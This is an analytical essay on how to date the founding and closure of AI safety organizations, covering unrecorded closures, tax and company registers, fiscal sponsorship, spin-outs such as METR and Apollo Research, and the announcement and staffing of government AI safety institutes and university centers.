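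Missing closures are the best-supported explanation for the low recorded closure rate. The table has no closures before 2024 and none among the groups that McAleese found later. Funding and universities probably keep the true closure rate well below that of ordinary new businesses. The sample is too small for a confident estimate, but 3 to 7 percent a year fits the evidence better than 1 percent.

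### How far the growth rate falls

In a fit to the logarithms of the yearly counts, a steady rate of unrecorded closures comes straight off the continuous growth rate. McAleese's 24 percent a year is a continuous rate of 21.5 percent. If groups really closed at 5 percent a year and his table captured 1 percent, the other four points have to come off, which leaves 17.5 percent, or 19 percent a year. The correction also implies how many groups must have existed in the past:

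| Unrecorded closures per year | Groups active in 2010 | 2017 | 2022 | Growth per year, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 39 | 24% |
| 2% | 4 | 13 | 41 | 22% |
| 4% | 5 | 15 | 44 | 19% |
| 6% | 7 | 18 | 47 | 17% |
| 10% | 13 | 24 | 53 | 12% |

The early columns are a useful check, because somebody should remember those groups. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that the field had about 30 technical researchers in 2017. Twenty-four groups would have averaged little more than one researcher each, so the bottom row is very unlikely. Fifteen groups of two people are possible, but four of those groups would have to have been forgotten. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's directory from 2012 and 2013 would be a good place to look for the earliest forgotten groups.

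Perhaps hardly any groups closed before 2020, because so few existed. If unrecorded closures began only in 2020, at 4 percent a year, the fitted growth rate falls from 24 to 23 percent. Even if the closure rate was 4 percent throughout, the correction adds only five groups to the count for 2022. Late discovery had a much larger effect on that count, which was 17 in McAleese's first list and 39 in his second.

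## Legal registers and fiscally sponsored projects

Legal registers are a good place to look for the closures that McAleese's tables lack. A registered charity or company has to file paperwork every year, and if it stops, the authorities eventually act even if nobody in the field has noticed. A closed group can stay on a map until an editor notices. Registers are much worse for dating foundings, because many AI safety groups spend their first years inside another organization and have no registration of their own.

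### What the registers record

In the United States, most public information about a nonprofit comes from Form 990, the return it files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year. The form lists the organization's year of formation, usually the year it was incorporated. The IRS also records a ruling date, the date it recognized the organization's tax exemption.

A charity's formation and ruling dates can fall in different years even when the paperwork goes quickly. The fiscal sponsor Ashgro was formed in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro*. Holdings' *Ashgro Inc*, which also uses tax data, gives a ruling date of January 2023 and lists the charity as active since then.

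A nonprofit that closes properly marks its last Form 990 as a final return. One that just stops filing automatically loses its tax exemption after three years, and the IRS adds it to a public list. For example, a group that stops work in June 2022 after filing its return for 2021 would miss the returns due in May 2023, May 2024 and May 2025. It would lose its exemption on the last of those dates, almost three years after it stopped work. The last return that shows salaries is a better guide to when the work ended.

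In the United Kingdom, Companies House publishes the exact dates of a company's incorporation and dissolution. Directors can apply to dissolve a company, and Companies House can strike one off if it stops filing. A company that has no significant transactions can stay on the register by filing dormant accounts. These accounts are very useful to anyone compiling founding and closure dates, because they are almost the only public documents in which an organization reports that it is dormant.

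A university group does not appear in either register. FHI was part of Oxford, so its closure did not dissolve a company or end a tax exemption. The same is true of most of the 15 professors' groups and individual researchers in McAleese's technical table.

Small nonprofits are also easy to miss. A charity with revenue under $50,000 can send the IRS a short electronic notice instead of a full return, and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* explains that its database leaves out groups that file only this notice. A group that is winding down can therefore seem to disappear from ProPublica a year or two before it closes. New groups may be missing for the same reason. Ashgro received $75,000 in 2022, which was only just enough to require a full return for its first year.

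A register entry can also make an active organization look closed. In January 2025, Cause IQ listed Ashgro's California charity registration as delinquent, with the status "May Not Operate or Solicit for Charitable Purposes". Ashgro had taken in $2.1 million in 2023 and was still hosting projects in 2025. The status meant some paperwork was late or missing in one state. A compiler should look for a second sign of closure, such as a lack of later grants, before recording one.

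### How fiscal sponsorship works

A group that wants donations but has no charity of its own can receive them through an existing charity, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. Convergence Analysis, an AI safety nonprofit that hosts a handful of outside teams, explains the arrangement from the sponsor's side in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. The group first signs an agreement with the charity. Donors then pay the charity, which holds the money, pays the group's salaries and expenses, files the tax returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose.

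Ashgro's *FAQs* describes the most complete form of fiscal sponsorship, known as Model A or comprehensive sponsorship. The project legally becomes part of Ashgro, and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro usually keeps 5 to 10 percent of the project's revenue. It recommends this arrangement for projects that are temporary or too small to run a charity, such as a researcher with a grant or a new policy group of five people.

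The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $165,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. At Ashgro's usual rates, sponsorship would cost between $8,250 and $16,500, and the rest would go to the project. The full $165,000 appears in tax records as Ashgro's income.

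If the project does well, it may eventually register its own nonprofit or company and move its staff, contracts and remaining money there. The register then shows a founding date that may be years after the work began. If the project runs out of money, its staff leave and the sponsor carries on, so the register shows neither a founding nor a closure.

A commenter on *Announcing SparkWell*, a post about a sponsorship program, compared the program with Impact Ops, which provides services to groups that have a legal entity or have decided to set one up. Unlike a sponsored project, a client of Impact Ops can outsource its operations and still appear in the register under its own name, so it can be dated like any other organization.

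### The sponsors

Ashgro's tax records list nine projects, according to Cause IQ. Five look like ordinary organizations: Orthogonal, Apart Research, ALTER, Timaeus and Kairos. The others are a fund, Robert Miles's YouTube channel, a website that introduces people to AI safety (Stampy) and a mental health program for researchers. A legal register records only one founding for all nine, Ashgro's in 2022.

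The mental health program gave researchers subsidized sessions with a professional who understood their work. Participants thought it had succeeded, but it ended when its money ran out. The closure will not appear in any register, and the only trace is a sentence in Ashgro's description of its activities. A closure rate calculated only from registered groups therefore leaves out cases like this.

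Rethink Priorities, a California think tank, has sponsored larger groups. Its Special Projects team began in July 2022 and had supported 12 of the 71 projects that had expressed interest, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile for grantmakers. The 12 cover projects that Rethink Priorities sponsored, incubated or started, so not all were outside groups that needed a charity to sponsor them. The team had brought 71 people onto the payroll for these projects, 42 of whom it had recruited itself. The projects' direct costs were $5.1 million in 2023.

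The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), one of the sponsored groups, is legally a department of Rethink Priorities. It answers to Rethink Priorities' board and uses its operations staff, but has its own funding policy. A list of AI safety organizations should still include IAPS, because it does distinct research under its own name.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mostly helps university researchers by paying for things that are slow or difficult to buy through the university. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes two for the InterACT Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, one of $775,000 to the university and one of $59,400 to BERI. The grant to BERI was operational support for a lab that existed independently of BERI. But BERI has also received grants on behalf of whole programs, including MATS, so its name on a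 grant isn't enough to tell which kind of help it gave.

Sponsorship makes it harder to use donors' records to find groups that have closed and disappeared from the lists. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* adds up $2.9 million in grants that other nonprofits reported giving Ashgro in 2023 and 2024. The largest, $1,176,285 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, has the stated purpose "General Nonprofit Support", so the tax returns don't identify the project for about 40 percent of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists are much more useful because they name both the group and the receiving charity in separate columns.

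### METR and the Alignment Research Center

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, began as ARC Evals, a project run by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley. The project had its first summer fellows in 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. On its old home page, ARC Evals described itself as a small team "housed at" ARC but largely separate from ARC's other work.

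According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and on 4 December that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit called METR. In February 2024 it described 2023 as its "first full year of operation", so METR itself evidently dates its start to 2022.

METR's tax records start more than a year after its team began work. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* gives 2024 as the founding year, and ProPublica has a single return, also for 2024. METR's net assets at the end of that year were $5,404,631, exactly its surplus for the year, so the new nonprofit must have started 2024 with no net assets.

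The return even gives a hint of when the staff changed employers. It lists pay for 11 people, six of whom also received pay from a related organization, presumably ARC. For four of the six, that pay was between 30 and 33 percent of their total for the year. If their monthly salaries stayed the same, they moved to METR's payroll around April 2024. (The other two shares, 22 and 40 percent, suggest March and May.)

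Websites that repackage these returns can introduce further errors, so it is better to take dates from the returns themselves. For example, Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* dates the same $13.6 million of revenue to 2025.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has had several names and hosts. It dates its founding to 2018, inside FHI, but says it succeeded two earlier groups, one at Yale from 2016 and one at Oxford from 2017. It makes more sense to record one founding than to count every name and legal form as a new organization, which would give foundings in 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2021, with three closures in between. The founding year could be 2016 or 2018, depending on whether the Yale group was an early form of the same organization or a separate one.

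GovAI left Oxford because Allan Dafoe, its director, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. The university did not allow him to hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his status there. GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly to reduce its administrative work, and most of its members were at other institutions by then.

The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence from Oxford to June 2021. That seems to be when GovAI announced its plans, while it was still raising money and forming a board. When it relaunched as a nonprofit, it was independent of Oxford but had temporary fiscal sponsorship from another charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. GovAI now gives the date as 2021, which is precise enough for an annual count.

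### Epoch AI and Apollo Research

Epoch announced its launch with seven founders and Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a first Open Philanthropy grant of $1.96 million in June 2022, and the group's director wrote in *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) that it had started three years earlier. Both dates put the founding about five months before ChatGPT's release.

By the end of April 2023, Open Philanthropy had awarded Epoch just over $9 million. Tax records for that year would list the money under Rethink Priorities. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI* shows that Rethink Priorities was still the receiving charity for a $600,000 grant from Tallinn in 2024. Epoch has since become a separate tax-exempt nonprofit, probably in 2024 or 2025. A count based on its registration would date one of the best-funded new groups of 2022 at least two years too late.

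Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has a similar history. It introduced itself on 29 May 2023, again with Rethink Priorities as sponsor (Apollo Research, 2023). It had some initial money and planned to hire once it had more. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists a $1.5 million grant from June 2023 under Apollo's name, so a grant list can make a sponsored project look like a separate legal entity.

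Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had been one of Epoch's seven founders. Epoch continued without him, so both foundings are real, but listing them separately makes them look more independent than they were, because they shared a sponsor, a funder and a founder.

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its work to grow and thought a company could expand faster than a nonprofit. The new company had already bought Apollo's intellectual property from the nonprofit side and raised money from investors, so it must have existed before the announcement and may well have been incorporated in 2025.

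Searching the British register might not help because a public benefit corporation is an American legal form, even though Apollo Research's 2023 funding request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, offered London salaries. Apollo also had not yet decided what would happen to its nonprofit side, except that the remaining money would go toward the same mission. If that side continues under another name, a compiler will have to decide whether it is a new group or what remains of the old one.

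### MATS and Timaeus

MATS began as a small pilot at the end of 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Open Philanthropy funded some of its early programs through grants to BERI. MATS is now an independent charity and seems to have registered around the start of 2024. By then it had trained several cohorts of researchers, some of whom had founded other organizations on McAleese's list. Dating MATS from its registration would make it look younger than those organizations.

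Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, announced itself in October 2023. Timaeus's executive director, Jesse Hoogland, recommends Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor, in Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*. Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes $1,557,000 for "Timaeus Research". This could be the name of a new legal entity or just the funder's name for the project, and Apollo's first grant shows that the name alone is not enough to tell which.

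The evidence of a change is clearer for Apart Research, another of Ashgro's nine projects. Its donation page, *Apart Research*, now gives Apart's own tax number and describes it as a nonprofit. The register will eventually list a formation year under that number, but Apart's work began earlier.

### Three ways to date the same groups

The table uses each group's own history where possible. "Independence" means leaving the first host or sponsor, whether or not the group then had a legal entity of its own.

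| Group | First work | First host or sponsor | Own legal entity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2018 | FHI | 2021 or later | 2021 |
| MATS | Late 2021 | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, then BERI | About 2024 | About 2024 |
| METR | 2022 | ARC | 2024, from tax data | December 2023 |
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | Rethink Priorities | Probably 2024 or 2025 | Probably 2024 or 2025 |
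| Apollo Research | May 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2025 or January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Ashgro | After 2023, if at all | After 2023, if at all |

Four of the six groups began work before ChatGPT came out. Only GovAI had become independent by then, and possibly none of them had a legal entity of their own. Most of the groups look like part of the growth that came before ChatGPT if they are dated by first work, but nearly all look like a reaction to it if they are dated by independence or incorporation.

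All six groups began with a host, so they are not typical. An independent nonprofit may incorporate within months of starting, in which case the choice of date hardly matters. But a few hosted groups are enough to change the field's measured growth. McAleese's table lists 23 technical organizations founded in 2021 and 2022 and 25 founded in 2023 and 2024, an increase of 9 percent. If using independence dates moved three of the 23 to the later period, the totals would be 20 and 28, an increase of 40 percent.

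The date a group started work is the best one for judging whether ChatGPT caused it to form, since ChatGPT could not have influenced a decision that had already been made. ARC Evals started before ChatGPT was released, but ChatGPT may still have contributed to the team becoming a separate nonprofit, METR. Interest in testing AI models grew a lot in 2023, which probably made it easier for the team to raise money on its own.

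However, if ARC Evals is dated from its first work in 2022, when it was still a team inside ARC, then other teams inside larger organizations should count too, including OpenAI's Superalignment team. A compiler could avoid this by including only teams that later left their hosts, but nobody can know which ones will leave until they do. The compiler would then have to wait until 2023 to add ARC Evals's 2022 founding, which is another kind of late discovery.

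A fiscally sponsored project such as Epoch should count from its first work, because it had its own name, leaders and funding from the start and used Rethink Priorities mainly for administration. Dating is harder for a team like ARC Evals, whose host did research in the same field. The date the team became independent is also reasonable in that case, provided the compiler treats every such team the same way.

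### The break-up of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one in Britain and one in the United States, that hosted projects linked to effective altruism, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In December 2023, it announced that its projects would become independent.

80,000 Hours completed its move out of fiscal sponsorship in 2025. It set up two legal entities with separate boards, although at least one person sits on both. Because 80,000 Hours had existed since 2011, someone compiling founding dates from legal registers would count two new organizations when there were none, and would date them about 14 years too late. The incorporation dates may also be earlier than the announced completion of the move, because a charity must exist before it can take over staff and contracts.

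A larger break-up could produce many such foundings at once. Suppose a charity hosts six projects and they all leave in the same year. Four register one entity each, and the other two each register one in Britain and one in the United States. The registers gain eight organizations that year, and they also record a closure if the old charity then dissolves, even though the number of working groups is still six.

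One group can have two legal entities even if it hasn't broken up. American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying, so some set up a sister organization for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists both Center for AI Safety, Inc. and Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc. as receiving charities. Someone compiling founding dates can usually spot these pairs from their names or shared directors. Spin-outs are harder to recognize if the project changes its name when it leaves, as ARC Evals did. In those cases, an old copy of the project's website is often the quickest way to check when the work began.

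## The gap between announcement and operation at government institutes and university centers

Legal registers rarely help date government institutes or university centers, because most are not separate legal entities. Compilers usually rely on press releases, which may come out long before anyone is hired. A release may also come months after staff have started work, as happened in Britain.

### Ten government institutes

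Since 2023 many governments have created institutes that test advanced AI models or advise on their risks. The British dates in this table, and most of the American ones, come from official documents or reports about those documents. The other dates are widely reported, but a compiler should check them against official pages before relying on a particular month.

| Body | Announced | Formally established | Gap in months | First head in post | First publication on testing |
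|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | October 2023 | November 2023 | 0 | June 2023 | February 2024 |
| United States | November 2023 | Unclear | Unknown | February 2024 | July 2024 |
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | 2 | February 2024 | September 2024 |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | February 2024 | 1 | June 2024 | Missing |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | 7 | Missing | Missing |
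| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | 6 | November 2024 | Missing |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | 0 | 2022, at an existing center | Missing |
| India | January 2025 | Missing | Unknown | Missing | Missing |
| France | January 2025 | January 2025 | 0 | No single head | Missing |
| Australia | November 2025 | Missing; planned for early 2026 | Unknown | Missing | Missing |

Among the seven bodies with both dates, the median gap between announcement and formal establishment is one month. The gap is short because a government can create a unit inside a ministry just by deciding to. Singapore gave the title of AI safety institute to an existing research center, and France gave a name to cooperation between existing state bodies, so neither had to build anything first.

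In Britain and Japan, the first head took up the post two months after the announcement. The gap was three months in the United States, five at the EU AI Office and six in South Korea, for a median of three. The first publication on testing came after nine months in the United States and Japan and ten in Britain, for a median of nine. These publications contained only guidance or descriptions of planned tests. Britain and the United States each took about 13 months to publish actual test results. The British figures count from the taskforce that preceded the institute.

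The date an institute was formally established is therefore a poor substitute for the date it began operating. The medians for heads and publications are also probably too low, because an institute that is slow to hire or publish has no date to include yet.

Lists of these institutes can also include ones that governments have only promised. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that governments have set up similar organizations in ten other countries. They link to a British announcement from May 2024, in which ten countries (including Britain) and the EU agreed to form a network of these institutes. At the time, Canada and South Korea had not yet opened theirs, and Australia did not announce one for another 18 months.

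### The British institute

On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), says the taskforce would develop "safe and reliable" models to rival ChatGPT and build up Britain's own capabilities. Since safety was only part of the plan, someone compiling a strict list of AI safety organizations could leave the taskforce out at this stage, for the same reason they could leave out MIRI before 2005.

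The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, started on 12 June. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he recalls that the responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had only one AI researcher at the time. Recruitment for the taskforce began in July, according to his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024).

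On 7 September 2023, the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. A minister told Parliament that the new name reflected the taskforce's role in evaluating risks from the most advanced models. By then its researchers had over 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, according to Computer Weekly. By the end of October, their combined experience had reached 150 years.

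Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a parliamentary committee that the prime minister had announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. A week later, on the last day of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the institute. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the taskforce's researchers formed the core of the new institute, Hogarth stayed as chair, and the advisory board also stayed. Only the safety work moved to the institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the taskforce's other functions, such as finding uses for AI in public services, remained in the ministry.

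The institute's leaders have given two different start dates for it. In February 2024, Hogarth wrote that it had been operating for almost eight months, which puts its start in June 2023. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, counted from the November 2023 summit.

The choice of founding date for Britain's institute doesn't affect an annual count, because every candidate date is in 2023. The month matters more to someone studying how quickly governments reacted to ChatGPT, and it is easy to get wrong. Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*, an entry in a database of policy changes, gives 2 November 2023 in its description but 1 January 2023 in its timeline. The January date is probably a placeholder for an unknown month and day. Anyone who sorted the database by that field would conclude that Britain founded its institute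 a month after ChatGPT's release, almost four months before it announced even the taskforce.

The AI Safety Institute most recently changed its name in February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The institute dates the change to 14 February, while DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) gives Hogarth the new title from 10 February. That page also splits his time as chair into three appointments, although he did the same job throughout.

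None of these changes was a closure, and only the start of the taskforce was a founding.

### The British institute in late 2026

In July 2026 the government announced that responsibility for the institute would move from DSIT to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a change that is neither a founding nor a closure. The move seems to have been at least under way by 23 September, when the Cabinet Office, rather than DSIT, published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Yet in late November the institute's website still placed it within DSIT.

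The UK government's July press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, also announced a new AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce despite the similar name. Its main purpose is to use AI for economic growth and better public services, so it doesn't belong in a count of AI safety organizations.

The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which its two directors warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times reported the warning in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,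 calls for global action*.

The British institute's access to new models is less secure than its budget, because AI companies share them voluntarily. Press reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October the minister for AI said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the institute lost access, much of its testing could stop without changing the count of active organizations.

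### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, according to CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Welcomes Elizabeth Kelly as Its First Director* (2024). The institute was to be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. On 2 November 2023, NIST was already inviting companies and researchers to join a consortium supporting the institute.

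Elizabeth Kelly, who came from the White House, became the institute's first director on 7 February 2024. Elham Tabassi, already at NIST, became chief technology officer. The consortium followed a day later, according to Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The consortium doesn't add an organization to the count, since its members kept working for their own employers.

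It is unclear whether the institute formally existed before Kelly's appointment. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release about the appointment, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the institute "will be established" at NIST in one sentence and "was established" there two sentences later. A compiler could cite the release for a founding date in either 2023 or 2024.

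The choice of founding date changes the annual counts. McAleese's 2025 table of non-technical organizations dates the American institute to 2023 and lists seven foundings that year and 11 in 2024, an increase of 57 percent. Dating the institute from the appointment of its first director in 2024 would make the totals six and 12, an increase of 100 percent. The later date seems better for measuring when the institute had its own leadership, although NIST's existing staff had begun preparing for it in 2023.

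More senior staff joined in spring 2024, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. In July the institute published draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, and in November it published its first test results, from a joint evaluation with the British institute.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the administration also adjusted the institute's priorities. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and innovation policy, CAISI became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI and would help companies develop voluntary standards.

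But NIST (2025) kept the center within the agency, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission. He works for an advocacy group that favored keeping the institute, so he had a reason to stress continuity. Still, CAISI's later work supports him. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese AI model, and testing models was one of the original institute's purposes.

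The renaming was therefore neither a founding nor a closure. Someone who defines AI safety narrowly might decide that the center no longer qualifies and record an exit from the field in 2025, but that decision would be based on the center's work rather than its name.

The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, although the new term covers exactly the same technologies for now. NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives nearly the same description of the center's role as in 2025, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". The center had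 been renamed by 30 November, presumably following the order, and the change does not affect the count.

The American center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The two bodies have changed names a total of five times since 2023. Counting each change as a closure would add five closures to the three that McAleese recorded across the field.

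### Announcements around summits

Governments like to have something to announce at a summit. Six of the ten institutes in the table date their announcement to within two weeks of one:

| Summit | Dates | Institutes announced within two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom, United States |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, Singapore |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | India, France |

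Those windows cover about 11 percent of the time between the first and last announcements in the table, so the clustering is probably not a coincidence. A reader could get the impression that governments built most of their capacity to test AI in three short periods.

Some institutes also appeared to exist before they did. In May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, Britain announced a partnership between its institute and Canada's, which did not open until November. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter from around the time of the Bletchley summit, groups Singapore with Britain and the United States as countries that had established new national bodies, but Singapore did not name its AI safety institute until May 2024.

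Hiring is much more gradual than announcements. Only the British institute has published enough staff figures to show this:

| Date | Institutes announced, out of ten | Technical staff at the British institute or taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 0 | At most 1 |
| Early February 2024 | 4 | 23 |
| Late May 2024 | 7 | More than 30 |
| November 2026 | 10 | More than 100 |

By the end of May 2024, governments had announced seven of the ten institutes, but the British one had only about 30 percent of the technical staff it would have in late 2026. It had hoped to grow faster, to 50 or 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The later figures are rounded and may define technical staff slightly differently, but that can't explain such a large difference.

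Summits can also speed up real work. The British team's combined experience tripled to 150 years between early September and the end of October 2023, while the taskforce was preparing demonstrations for the Bletchley summit. By January it had risen only to 168 years. Combined experience doesn't measure headcount directly, and people left as well as joined, but most of the first team was probably in place before the institute officially began.

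Annual counts hide the clustering and can even reverse its effect. Three of the ten institutes were announced in 2023, four in 2024 and three in 2025. Only the British institute was formally established in 2023, while five were established in 2024, or six if the American institute is dated from the appointment of its first director. An annual chart would therefore show a jump in 2024 if it used establishment dates, but not if it used announcements.

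### China's association and the Beijing institute

China doesn't have an obvious counterpart to the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared around the time of the Paris summit, presents itself to foreign governments as that counterpart, but it is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. It is unclear whether it has its own researchers, so including it in a count might overstate the number of new research groups.

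The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is easier to recognize as an organization because it has a director, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and publishes research. Its abbreviation, Beijing-AISI, makes it sound like a national AI safety institute, but its government support comes from the city of Beijing. It therefore belongs in a general count of AI safety organizations but not in a count of national institutes.

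Counting the French and Indian institutes but not China's association would be inconsistent, unless the count is limited to bodies that a government formally created. Like China's association, the French institute coordinates existing bodies and has no legal structure of its own, and India plans to spread its institute's work across several universities. A count of organizations with their own staff might have to exclude all three.

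### University centers

A university center's launch can come years before its first researchers or after them. Three centers founded in the 2010s show the range:

| Center | Public launch | First researchers | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | 2015 | Three years |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | December 2015 | 2016 | Under a year |
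| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | Already at work | Negative |

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In late 2012 it had well-known founders and newspaper coverage but little money. All three founders had other work, and the center's first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until 2015. A count by launch date therefore includes the center for about three years when it had hardly any research staff.

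The Leverhulme Centre had a £10 million grant when Cambridge announced it, so it could start recruiting almost at once. It officially opened in October 2016. Using that date would also be reasonable, but it would move the center's founding from 2015 to 2016.

When CHAI launched at Berkeley in August 2016, Stuart Russell was already a professor there with students working on AI safety. That June, he and three colleagues, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had released a paper on how a robot could learn what a person wants. The launch brought new money and a name to an existing group. CHAI's operating date is therefore 2016 or earlier, depending on when Russell's group had done enough safety research to count.

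The two Cambridge centers and CHAI launched between 2012 and 2016, but the Cambridge centers' first researchers arrived in 2015 and 2016, and CHAI's were at work by 2016. Launch dates therefore make growth at these centers look more gradual than research start dates do. The government institutes were announced close together, but hiring in Britain continued for years, so announcement dates make growth there look more sudden. Because the error can go in either direction, a compiler can't correct it by shifting every launch date by the same amount.

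The timing of funding probably explains much of the difference between the two Cambridge centers. For a new university center, the date of the first large grant may be a better guide to when research started than the launch date.

### OpenAI and LawZero

OpenAI's founders announced it and named its first researchers on 11 December 2015, and the team began working together in early January 2016. The gap was less than a month, but it spanned New Year, so OpenAI's founding can be dated to either year. McAleese's 2025 technical table lists it under 2016.

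Moving one organization's start date from 2016 to 2015 would raise the number of active technical organizations at the end of 2015 from five to six. The count for 2016 would stay at ten, so growth in 2016 would fall from 100 percent to 67 percent. The fitted growth rate from 2010 to 2025 would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

LawZero is closer to the Berkeley case. Yoshua Bengio announced this nonprofit on 3 June 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design. It launched with about $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers, after being incubated at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, so people must have been working on it before June. The announcement gives the right founding year if that work began in 2025, but is a year late if the team had already formed at Mila in 2024. A compiler would need the researchers' start dates to find out.
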